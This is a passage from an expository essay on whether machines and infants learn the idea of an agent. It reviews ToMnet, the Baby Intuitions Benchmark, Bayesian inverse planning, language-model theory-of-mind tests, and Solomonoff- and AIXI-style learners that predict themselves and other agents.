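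The next agents pursued goals, planning perfectly with their own rewards for four objects and a small penalty for every step. The ToMnet received only a single step from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with each one. Even with no past steps, it predicted that agents would move out of corners and take an object if it was the only one within reach. When the character summary had only two numbers, agents with the same preferred object ended up with similar summaries, even if the network's only task was to predict the next step.

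Rabinowitz and colleagues then made the penalty for moving 50 times as large for a fifth of the agents, which therefore usually took whatever was nearest. Given an episode in which an agent went a long way for the orange object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from anywhere in the grid. Given one in which the agent took a nearby green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would take something nearby next time. Ten-month-olds seem to make a similar inference from how much effort an agent makes.

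In a harder test, the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 of them, the ToMnet identified the kind of each of 120 new agents from their past behaviour. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that its designers had not known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

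### False beliefs in a grid

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a story about Sally, who puts something in one place and leaves. Someone moves it while she is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. To pass, children must separate what they know themselves from what Sally knows.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne test, which tests whether someone understands that others can hold false beliefs. An agent that could see only the 5-by-5 area around it had to visit a star before collecting its favourite object. When it reached the star, there was a one-in-ten chance that the objects would swap places. If they swapped out of its sight, the agent headed back towards where it had last seen its favourite. Their network, ToMnet, was given the entire grid, including the swap, and still predicted that the agent would go to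 the old place. More surprisingly, it made similar predictions even when its training data contained no swaps.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the ToMnet had learned a concept of belief. It predicted that distant swaps would affect the agents' behaviour somewhat, so it had not learned a sharp limit to what they could see. A rule such as "changes far away matter less" would produce much the same pattern. But when the population included agents with different fields of view, the ToMnet adjusted its predictions to each agent's field of view, which it had to infer from the agent's past behaviour. A single rule about distance can't do that, so the network had at least learned that agents differ in which changes affect them.

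In a final experiment, the ToMnet also learned to predict where an agent believed each object was, but it needed labels to do so. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report their beliefs, then trained the ToMnet to predict those reports. They acknowledge that nobody has such access to other people's beliefs, but suggest that people's access to their own mental states might be a good enough substitute. This is close to the earlier proposal that an infant uses her own reaches as labelled examples.

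### What the designers supplied

The ToMnet has no formula for planning, no list of possible goals and no assumption that agents are rational. Its designers did not change the basic design from one population to the next. They gave it a great deal of help in other ways:

- They sorted the episodes by agent, so the network never had to work out that two episodes showed the same individual.
- It saw the whole grid at every moment, along with each action the agent took.
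- Its training targets included which object the agent would take, which directed it towards the facts that matter for goals.
- It had one network for lasting traits and another for passing states.
- Nothing in the grid moved by itself except the agent.

The behaviour ToMnet learned from also came from programs that the designers had built to seek rewards. That alone doesn't disqualify the result, since infants also learn by watching people pursue goals. The bigger difference is that an infant also sees curtains, shadows and falling spoons. ToMnet's world contained only one candidate for agency, so it didn't have to discover that some things are agents and others are not.

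ToMnet also never had to deal with agents very different from those it had trained on. In the experiments with random agents, a ToMnet predicted less well when its test agents came from another population, so it had learned a prior about a particular population. A benchmark from a group at New York University tested whether this kind of learning would carry over to new situations.

### Films for babies and machines

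*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses films that both infants and networks can watch, in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight short films that establish how an agent behaves, followed by either an expected or an unexpected ending. The movement in the unexpected ending is usually familiar but makes little sense for that agent. A network passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

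The benchmark has five sets of tasks:

- **Preference:** This is Woodward's test of two objects that change places, with a moving shape instead of a hand.
- **Multi-agent:** A new agent appears, and the observer should not assume that it has the first one's preference.
- **Inaccessible goal:** Walls surround the preferred object, so going to the other one is no longer surprising.
- **Efficient action:** An obstacle disappears or moves, and the agent should take the new shortest path, unless it has wasted effort before.
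- **Instrumental action:** The agent has been fetching a key to open a barrier, and should ignore the key when nothing blocks its way.

Networks first train on 28,000 episodes of simpler behaviour, all with the expected ending. These episodes include each element of the test, but not in the combinations the test uses. For example, in some training episodes an agent chooses between two objects right beside it, and in others it walks to a single distant object. In the test, it walks to one of two distant objects.

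Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks based on the ToMnet's design. All three learned the training tasks but did badly on the preference task. Two of them usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The third scored 26.3 percent, much worse than guessing, because it had learned the location the agent went to instead of the object. The networks were good at predicting short paths, but two of them predicted efficient movement even for agents that had been taking pointless detours.

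Infants did better on preference but were far from perfect on the other tasks. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the films to 11-month-olds over video calls. After a first experiment with two tasks, they ran a preregistered study that gave 58 infants up to six tasks. The infants looked longer when the agent went to a different object (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). They showed no reliable difference on the other four tasks. In the task with a new agent, they looked slightly longer at the ending the designers had labeled as expected, perhaps because the new agent itself was interesting.

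It is impressive that infants passed any of these tasks, since the agents were plain shapes without faces or limbs, seen from an unfamiliar angle. The infants had only eight short films to get used to the agents, though they also had 11 months of experience watching people. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants have principles of common-sense psychology that the networks lack. On the two tasks the infants passed, the evidence supports a difference only for preference, because the networks also predicted that efficient agents would act efficiently, and did so more strongly than the infants.

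The researchers also suggest that infants expect efficiency even from agents that have been inefficient, but this claim is less well supported. The infants' reaction to such agents was not significant by itself (p = 0.119), and the researchers rely on the fact that it did not differ reliably from the infants' reaction to efficient agents.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how closely each network's pattern of surprise matched the infants' across all six tasks. The networks' average errors ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a hypothetical observer that was never surprised had an error of 0.143. The networks didn't behave like infants, but the infants' reactions were weak enough that showing no reaction matched them better than any network did.

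### Putting the planner back in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) took the opposite approach and wrote the idea of an agent into the program. In its model, every agent has a probability of choosing each object and a level of efficiency, β, the same β as in the Boltzmann formula. On each trial the agent picks a goal and moves towards it as the formula predicts.

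The program infers goals by inverse planning, like the observer in the corridor, but it also carries what it learns about an agent from one trial to the next. Suppose it starts by treating a blue object and a red one as equally likely choices, counting each as if the agent had already chosen it once. After the agent chooses blue eight times, the count is nine to one, so the program expects blue again with 90 percent probability. It starts over with each new agent. It estimates β in the same way, so it comes to expect wandering from an agent that often wanders.

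An ending counts as implausible if it sharply changes the program's estimate of the agent's goal or of β, or if it is very unlikely under the model. The program scored between 96.0 and 99.7 percent on the five sets of tasks.

Such scores show that these assumptions are enough to solve the benchmark, but not that they couldn't have been learned. The program also had other advantages over the networks. It received the positions of things directly, without having to find them in a picture, and it knew the rules for walls, keys and locks. If the agent can't reach an object, the model removes that object from the list of goals, which is exactly what the inaccessible-goal task tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tuned the final judgement of plausibility on artificial episodes. For this reason, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) declined to compare the program with their own network in *Neural Reasoning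 about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*.

The program is also not a good model of babies, who failed to show the expected reaction in four of the tasks it solved almost perfectly. Its answers are closer to those an adult who understood the films would give.

### Better networks

Later networks came closer to matching the infants than the first ones had. One, tested by Hein and Diepold (2022) in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, was a video transformer, which can relate any part of a film to any other part. But when they examined its errors, they found that it tended to exploit quirks of the training films.

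Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, also uses a transformer, but it takes a graph of each frame as input instead of the image. Each point in the graph represents an object and includes its shape, colour and position. Lines between the points represent relations such as "adjacent" or "to the left of". The table gives accuracy in percent. The copying network and the video network are two of the three that Gandhi and colleagues tested.

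| Task | Copying network | Video network | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient action | 88.8 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Instrumental action | 67.0 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The video transformer learned that agents prefer particular objects but not that different agents can have different preferences. IRENE seems to have the reverse problem. This makes little sense if either network has a general idea of an agent, since it is hard to see how a learner could understand that preferences belong to individuals without noticing what an individual prefers. IRENE may have learned only to be less certain when an unfamiliar shape appears.

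IRENE's improvement came partly from structure built in by hand. The graph labels one of the points "agent", so IRENE did not have to learn which shape was the agent. The choice of relations also mattered. When Bortoletto and colleagues kept only the lines between neighbouring things, accuracy rose to 98.2 percent on the multi-agent task but fell to 31.7 percent on one test of efficient paths. The architecture mattered as well, since replacing the transformer with an older kind of network reduced accuracy to about chance both on the multi-agent task and in telling efficient agents from inefficient ones.

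The training data had a less consistent effect. IRENE usually did worse with fewer kinds of training episode, but leaving out every episode with a key and a barrier hardly changed its average score. It also raised the score on the instrumental tasks from 71.5 to 80.4 percent. Without barriers in its training data, IRENE apparently predicted that agents would go straight to their goals, which is correct in two of the three kinds of instrumental test.

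In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) returned to raw images and trained a transformer only to predict the next frame of a video, without labels for agents or actions. It did better on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark than earlier networks that learned from data. It had trained on twelve new kinds of episode as well as the original four, so both the data and the architecture may have helped.

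Li and colleagues also wrote eight harder tasks. One pair tests whether a network can tell agents from objects. In some films a shape starts moving by itself and goes to one of two targets, while in others it moves only after a spinning bar hits it. The targets then swap places, and a square hides how the shape starts to move. An observer should expect the shape to go to its old target only if it had been moving by itself. Other tasks involve false beliefs, helping and imitation. The transformer did poorly on the new tasks overall, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that complex social interactions are hard to learn about from visual data alone.

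*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) uses these results to argue for building infants' concepts into AI models. But all the networks in these tests were small and were given only cartoon grids. Their failures are evidence about learning from tens of thousands of short films, but much weaker evidence about what a large modern network could learn from varied video.

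### Learning from what people write

Language models are the strongest evidence that a general learner can come to model agents. They are first trained to predict the next word of a text, with nothing about goals or beliefs built into their design. By 2023 they could answer many of the standard questions in the Sally-Anne test of false belief, but those stories are common online, so a model might have memorised the pattern.

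That year the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the stories slightly, in ways that should reverse the answers. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she should think it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam expected chocolate. Li and colleagues cite his work as evidence that the models' successes were fragile. Later models handle such changes much better, although Ullman's stories are now on the internet as well.

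A more revealing test is whether a model can use a person's beliefs to predict their actions. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories in which a person lacks important information. For example, a shopper picks up a closed tube of mouldy crisps. The models tested usually identified that she didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the crisps. A model can evidently learn to describe beliefs before it can reliably connect them to actions, which is what an observer of agents most needs to do.

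Models also perform unevenly when tested with pictures. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tested models that take both images and text. Some of its questions about intentions used cartoons like those in infant studies, and others used ambiguous real-life scenes. The models were better at working out what people intended than how a scene looked from someone else's position. In humans, both skills are usually considered parts of one ability.

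In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues looked inside a version of the language model Llama to study how it answers questions about characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each put a drink in a container and may or may not see what the other does. They found that the model gives each character, container and drink an internal tag based on the order in which it appears in the story. To answer a question about what a character believes, the model uses the tags to look up the right drink. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model also uses information about what the other did. When the researchers altered the tags, the answers changed as this explanation predicts.

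So the model was calculating its answers, not just recalling memorised ones. Much of this mechanism keeps track of information in a way that would work equally well for a story about who owns which drink. The rule that seeing something changes what a person believes is specific to minds, and the model must have learned it from text.

### Predicting what people choose

Researchers have also trained networks on records of people's decisions. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a Llama model further trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than established psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing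 spaceships with flying carpets.

Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of experiment, with its own assumptions about memory, learning or attitudes to risk. Centaur did without such assumptions, which makes it a striking success for general learning. Binz and colleagues also presented it as a step towards a unified model of human cognition, and that claim drew most of the criticism.

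Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur can behave in ways no human could. It could repeat as many as 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose a particular option. A person would obey, but Centaur often still made the same choices as the original participants. It seems to have relied partly on regularities in the sequences of choices, which doesn't require modeling what the participants were trying to do.

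These criticisms don't make Centaur's predictions any less accurate in experiments like those it trained on, but they matter for its predictions outside that range. Centaur resembles the observer in the corridor who counts the walker's steps, except that it was trained on far more behavior, in many more settings. As with any predictor, accuracy alone would not establish what the people wanted.

### Does text give the answer away?

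When people write about others, they often mention what those others want and believe. For example, "She crossed the road because she wanted to avoid him" contains an action, a goal and the relation between them. A language model trains on an enormous number of such sentences, so in effect it has labelled examples like those that Schwarzer and colleagues gave their network, though the labels in text are less reliable.

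Language models learn from text, which is a good objection to using them as evidence about infants. An 11-month-old understands few words and can't learn from novels that people go around obstacles to get what they want. People must also have had the concept of a goal before they could write about it. Success with text therefore shows that a network can learn the concept from people who already have it, but not that it can discover the concept by watching.

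But the objection doesn't restore the general case for built-in priors about agency. A language model starts from random weights, and its design includes no planner or agent detector. If it learns to use the concept of a goal correctly in new situations, then a learner can get the concept from data, and the remaining dispute is about which data are sufficient. Children might also get part of the concept from language, once they understand sentences such as "he wants his biscuit". That could help explain how they come to talk about beliefs at four, but not what three-month-olds expect of a hand.

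Researchers could test the objection by training a language model on text with every mention of wants, beliefs and intentions removed, leaving only descriptions of what people did. This would be hard to do thoroughly, because ordinary verbs such as "search", "hide" and "offer" also imply goals. Film avoids this problem because it contains no words for mental states, although the person filming has usually pointed the camera at people doing something.

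Research on physical objects gives some idea of what networks can learn from video. One network trained to predict natural video could tell the physically possible video from the impossible one in 98 percent of pairs on one benchmark, but in only 62 percent on another. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), which used a newer benchmark with natural shadows, moving cameras and objects that pass out of sight, suggests that video alone may not be enough. Goals should be harder to learn from video than solid objects are, because goals aren't visible.

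## Would a general-purpose predictor arrive at the idea of an agent by itself?

The networks tested so far were limited, so their failures don't show what an ideal general learner would need. In an online exchange with Cameron Berg, Steven Byrnes argued that people need no special tools for understanding minds, apart from the innate detectors that connect what they learn to feelings.

Berg had suggested that theory of mind is basically inverse reinforcement learning. When a man opens the fridge, we infer that he believes there is food in it and that he wants some. Byrnes agreed that we can fit such a model to a person, but pointed out that we can also fit one to a car engine. To think "Sally believes the sky is green", we have to imagine a world that differs from the real one and relate the two, just as we do when we think about what would happen to an engine if someone painted it green.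 Another commenter argued that theory of mind comes "for free" with good prediction, because nobody can predict people well without understanding what they think and feel.

Byrnes added that two autistic people had told him they learned to understand others much as one learns how engines work, and that both were very good at it. Berg doubted that this showed much because, as he understood it, autistic people typically lack ordinary theory of mind, so these two might be exceptions. Even if autistic people do use some other method and have social difficulties, he did not see how that would show that IRL is only part of what everyone else does. Byrnes replied that in the study Berg had cited, autistic adults passed false-belief tests when asked to. They failed only when they had to look ahead to the right place unprompted, perhaps because the scene did not interest them.

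Anecdotes about autistic adults can't settle the question, since they have human brains and decades of experience. Byrnes also limits his claim to the general-purpose tools that human brains happen to have, and says he can imagine other sets that would not be enough to understand both minds and engines.

### The price of an idea

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, makes the claim that a general-purpose predictor would arrive at the idea of an agent by itself more precise. It describes an ideal learner whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. The learner predicts with the weighted average of all the programs and gives more weight to those that predict well.

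The usual measure of a bad prediction is the logarithm, to base 2, of 1 divided by the probability the learner gave to what happened. An event it thought 50 percent likely costs it 1 bit, and one it thought 88 percent likely costs 0.18 bits. Suppose that a program d of length ℓ really does produce the observations. The learner's average, M, includes d with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so

M(observations) ≥ 2^−ℓ × d(observations)

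Taking logarithms gives

total loss of M − total loss of d ≤ ℓ

However long the learner observes, its total loss never exceeds the true program's by more than that program's length in bits. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call this a very strong learning property in *Agents and Devices*.

Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to write down the idea of an agent, meaning a routine that turns any goal into behaviour. One learner has this routine built in and another does not. The second learner can write any program that the first can, using at most 1,000 more bits, so its predictions can never fall more than about 1,000 bits behind in total. Over ten million observations, that is a trivial ten-thousandth of a bit per observation.

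With only a dozen observations, the built-in routine could be decisive. Twelve yes-or-no observations can favour one hypothesis over coin-flipping by a factor of at most 2^12, or 4,096, so a hypothesis that starts with a handicap of 2^1,000 would still have almost no influence on the learner's predictions.

A predictor that saw only one walker in one corridor would never benefit from the idea of an agent. If she steps left 88 percent of the time, "she usually steps left" is a short program and predicts her as well as any theory about boxes. The idea becomes useful when it applies to many agents. Suppose that describing a new walker's habits takes 20 bits, but describing her goal takes only 1 bit because there are two boxes. A routine that predicts steps from goals then saves 19 bits per walker, and after 53 walkers the total saving exceeds the length of the routine itself. A three-month-old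 who has watched thousands of reaches may have seen enough to learn the idea this way, but a newly hatched chick has seen nothing, so its preferences must come from elsewhere.

The figure of 1,000 bits is invented, and the real figure would depend on the programming language. It would be close to zero in a language with a command for "agent", so the choice of language is itself a prior. The bound also covers only prediction, and a program can predict someone perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants, as the degenerate pairs of planner and reward illustrate.

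### Learners that can actually run

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner exactly, and Ortega (2026) points out in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* that no learner a computer can run has the same guarantee. If the walker has a copy of any such predictor, she can work out which way it predicts she will go, then go the other way. Her behaviour comes from a program only slightly longer than the predictor, yet the predictor is wrong every time.

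A computable learner may still predict the output of every program up to some length n. But Ortega cites a proof that the learner's own length must then grow at least in proportion to n, so a short learner can't predict everything complicated well.

Solomonoff's bound also doesn't account for the time it takes to find a good hypothesis. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no brain could try them all. Neural networks instead search by making many small improvements, and there is no theorem for how long this would take to produce the idea of an agent. A built-in prior might therefore help even a learner with plenty of data, by sparing it the search. Language models seem to have learned something like this idea without such a prior, which is a reason for optimism.

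### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues studied when the idea of an agent improves an explanation by comparing two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" description states directly how the system responds to its inputs, while an "agent" description states what it is trying to achieve. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than the goal of reaching the ground, which doesn't explain why the stone takes a curved path. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, the agent description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the device description, which is a huge list of numbers.

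If the two kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move. With 24 possible situations and four moves in each, there were about 280 trillion different devices, not counting random errors. Each agent's goal was one of the balloons. The table shows the loss of each kind of description, measured in natural logarithms, so each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

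| What the triangle did | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to a balloon made "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". Even the wasteful route favoured "agent", because a simple device would have had trouble reaching that balloon at all.

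The fifth row depends on the extra assumption that agents sometimes change their minds. Without it, the loss when modeling the triangle as an agent was 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the triangle looked like a device. The same movements can therefore be evidence for or against agency, depending on what the observer already believes about agents.

The observer in these experiments started with a correct map, a list of the four possible goals and a procedure for working out the best moves towards each. It also assumed that an agent takes one of the best moves except for a certain proportion of errors. The experimenters had already separated the triangle from its surroundings and decided what counted as its inputs and outputs. The experiments show how an observer that already has the idea of an agent could decide when to use it, but not how the observer could get the idea.

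Orseau and colleagues note that if the devices include every computer program, as in Solomonoff's method, then some of them contain an interpreter for agents, a routine that takes a goal and works out what to do. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits, so describing it as an agent can never save more than that. A general predictor with no category for agents therefore loses at most a fixed number of bits, like the learner that needed 1,000 extra bits.

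This changes if computing time also counts, as it must for any real observer. Running the interpreter takes time, so a device that contains it is penalised. But the agent descriptions in this scheme can use their planning procedure without a penalty, so Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising long descriptions of goals twice as heavily. The size of this correction depends on a judgement about how common agents are, which the theory cannot supply.

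### Doing and watching

A learner that also acts has another source of evidence, but it has to treat its own actions differently from other people's. Suppose one of the two boxes in the corridor contains food, and which one varies from day to day. A man who can see inside the boxes always walks to the one with food. A learner that can't see inside notices that whenever he walks left, the food is on the left. If the learner then walks left and infers from its own step that the food is there, it will be wrong on half the days, because its step, unlike the man's, wasn't based on knowing where the food was.

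Statisticians write this as the difference between P(Y | X), the probability of Y when one observes X, and P(Y | do(X)), its probability when one brings X about. Ortega argues that a learner should never count its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, because they are choices. Suppose two hypotheses agree completely about how the world responds to actions, but the learner would go left with a probability of 90 percent under the first and 10 percent under the second. The learner finds them equally plausible, chooses at random in proportion to its beliefs, and happens to go left. If it counts this as evidence, it becomes 90 percent sure of the first hypothesis, and the chance that it goes left again rises from 50 to 82 percent. Its belief and its habit of going left are both getting stronger, although it has learned nothing about the world.

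Ortega's rule avoids this by updating only on the world's responses:

new weight of a hypothesis ∝ old weight × P(response | history, own action)

The learner observes someone else's step to the left, so that step does count as evidence. This suggests a limit on what infants can learn by acting. An infant's own reaches are good evidence about what reaching does, but she can't learn from them how another person's reach depends on what that person has seen. She has to learn that by watching other people or get it from some assumption about them.

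Ortega also proves that a learner of this kind can learn to imitate. The learner and the world take turns to write in a single record. At certain places in the record, something like a coin toss decides whether the world writes the next action or the learner has to supply it. The learner acts by sampling from its own prediction of what comes next. The theorem compares its actions with those the world would have written in the same places. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected total difference is at most

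r × C

where C depends on the length of the program that describes the world, and r is the highest ratio the odds can reach of the learner having to act rather than watch. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the coin is fair and there is always exactly one right action, the learner will make no more than 693 mistakes on average, however long it goes on. If it has to act nine times out of ten, the limit is about 6,200.

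The theorem is a strong result for general learning because it does not mention goals, planning or rationality. But it requires that the learner can't tell, before committing to an action, whether it will act or only watch. If it could tell, it might learn a pattern for watching and have no evidence about the pattern for acting. Infants rarely meet this condition, because they nearly always know whether a hand is their own or their mother's. The record also uses the same symbols for the learner's actions and the demonstrator's. Language models do read and write in the same symbols, and Ortega thinks the account fits them unusually well. For a learner with a body, though, the theorem assumes a solution to the correspondence problem, which is how to map another's actions onto one's own.

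### A learner that includes itself

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an ideal learner that acts. It predicts its environment by Solomonoff's method and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The model places AIXI outside its environment, like a person playing a video game.

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed Self-AIXI, a variant that also predicts its own actions. It plans only one step ahead and uses predictions of its own later behaviour to judge what will follow. But its beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about its environment, so what it learns about itself doesn't affect what it expects of other agents.

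*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner whose hypotheses are "universes", programs that each produce both the learner's actions and everything it observes, including the behaviour of other agents. The learner updates on its own actions as well as its observations.

Suppose such a learner is predicting whether it will go left or right at a fork, and which way a stranger will go. It assigns a probability of 40 percent to both going left, 40 percent to both going right, and 10 percent to each case in which they go different ways. Once it observes itself going left, its probability that the stranger will go left rises from 50 to 80 percent. If it had treated the two choices as independent, each of the four cases would have had a probability of 25 percent, and its probability that the stranger will go left would have stayed at 50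 percent.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by the "degree of structural similarity",

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

where π is the learner's own policy, ν is its environment, including any other agents, and w is the probability the learner gives to each before it has observed anything. In the example, S is log₂(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.68 bits, when both go the same way. It is −1.32 bits when they go different ways.

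Solomonoff's bound limits the loss of a learner with connected beliefs to −log w(π, ν), and the loss of one with separate beliefs to −log (w(π) × w(ν)). The second limit minus the first is exactly S, so the connected learner has the better guarantee when the other agent really is similar and a worse one when it is not. Meulemans and colleagues warn that these are only upper limits, and that in some cases the two learners predict equally well even though S is large. They also prove that the connected learner does at least as well on average, but this average weights each universe by the connected learner's own prior, so it measures success in the kinds of world that learner expected.

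This learner treats its own actions as evidence, which Ortega says one should never do. Much of the conflict comes from how the two learners choose. Ortega's learner acts by sampling from its beliefs, so updating on its own action would make it more confident in a belief it had sampled by chance. The learner that Meulemans and colleagues describe chooses by planning, so its choice can be evidence of what similar planners will choose.

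The difference matters most in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. An agent that takes its copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores more whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's expects the copy to do the same, so it cooperates. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Predicting what the copy will do is an easier problem, and the agent's own choice is clearly useful evidence for it.

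### Is the similarity learned or assumed?

The numbers at the fork were assumed, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's weights always connect the learner with its environment to some extent, whichever universal programming language is used. They also prove that some choices of policy and environment make S arbitrarily large, because programs can reuse code. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies of the same agent take little more than 1,000. Therefore, even before it has met any other agents, a learner that prefers short programs expects to meet ones like itself.

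So the learner assumes some similarity, but not specifically between agents. The same preference for reusing code would lead it to expect two rivers or two clocks to work alike. The theorem also doesn't establish that any particular stranger resembles the learner. The learner has to find that out from what the stranger does, and a few disagreements at similar forks would overturn a 4-to-1 expectation.

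Observation can't correct the assumption of similarity in this way when it concerns what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that reversing both the walker's planner and her goals explains her behaviour equally well. For a learner that knows its own goals and how it plans for them, the unreversed explanation is shorter because it reuses the learner's own planner, but only by the few bits needed to write two sign changes. If that takes 10 bits, the learner will favour the unreversed explanation by 1,024 to 1 from the start, and watching her will never change those odds.

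A preference for simplicity may therefore be enough to give an observer the assumption it needs about planning, provided that the learner already knows its own goals. This prior is much smaller than a built-in theory of rational action, but it is rather fragile, because its strength depends on how many bits it takes to encode the changes of sign in the learner's programming language.

### Agents that predict each other

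The guarantees for these learners hold only if their hypotheses include the truth. Game theorists say a learner's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give the actual world, including the other agents in it, a probability above zero. If an observer considers only walkers with fixed habits, its beliefs have no grain of truth about a walker who watches the observer and changes her route to avoid it. More data may not help, because none of the observer's hypotheses describes her.

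When two learners model each other, adding a missing hypothesis to one learner's list can create a gap in the other's, and this can go on forever. Suppose Ann adds Bob's policy to her list. Her predictions change, so her best policy changes too, and it may no longer be on Bob's list. When Bob adds it, his own policy changes and may no longer be on Ann's. To avoid this, they need lists that already include the best policies of learners who use those lists.

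Solomonoff's programs don't meet this requirement. AIXI's hypotheses cover a very wide range of environments, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing a second AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that a learner can fail even in a very simple environment when its actions fall outside its hypotheses. Their learner uses Solomonoff's method to predict a single sequence of its own actions and observations, and each observation repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the learner never reliably gives the correct observation a probability near 1. No computer program could produce those sequences, and they don't know whether the learner would ever choose one. Part of the problem is that Solomonoff's probabilities add up to less than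 1, because some programs stop without producing any more output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the learner learn any environment that involves no chance, but whether this works for environments with chance is an open question.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) breaks the circle with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program can consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. A learner whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle has a grain of truth even in a world with other learners as powerful as itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to any computable game, including games whose rules the players don't know. Its strategies are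 limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has.

The 2025 paper also fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI's hypotheses included its own policy, whereas the 2025 paper constructs a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. Meulemans and colleagues do the same for learners with connected beliefs. In their theory, such learners can come to predict one another accurately, including what each expects the others to expect of it, and so on without limit.

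Meulemans and colleagues prove that even with a grain of truth, a learner that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never find the best policy if its programming language is badly chosen. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues, who had expected such failures only with exotic sets of hypotheses.

All these learners have unlimited time to compute, so their hypotheses can include agents as complex as themselves. A brain can't hold a separate, complete model of every other brain it might meet. But it can reuse its own way of choosing and change only the goal and the point of view, as Raileanu and colleagues' agents did in their grid games. For a learner with limited resources, assuming that others are like itself may be the only feasible way to include them among its hypotheses.
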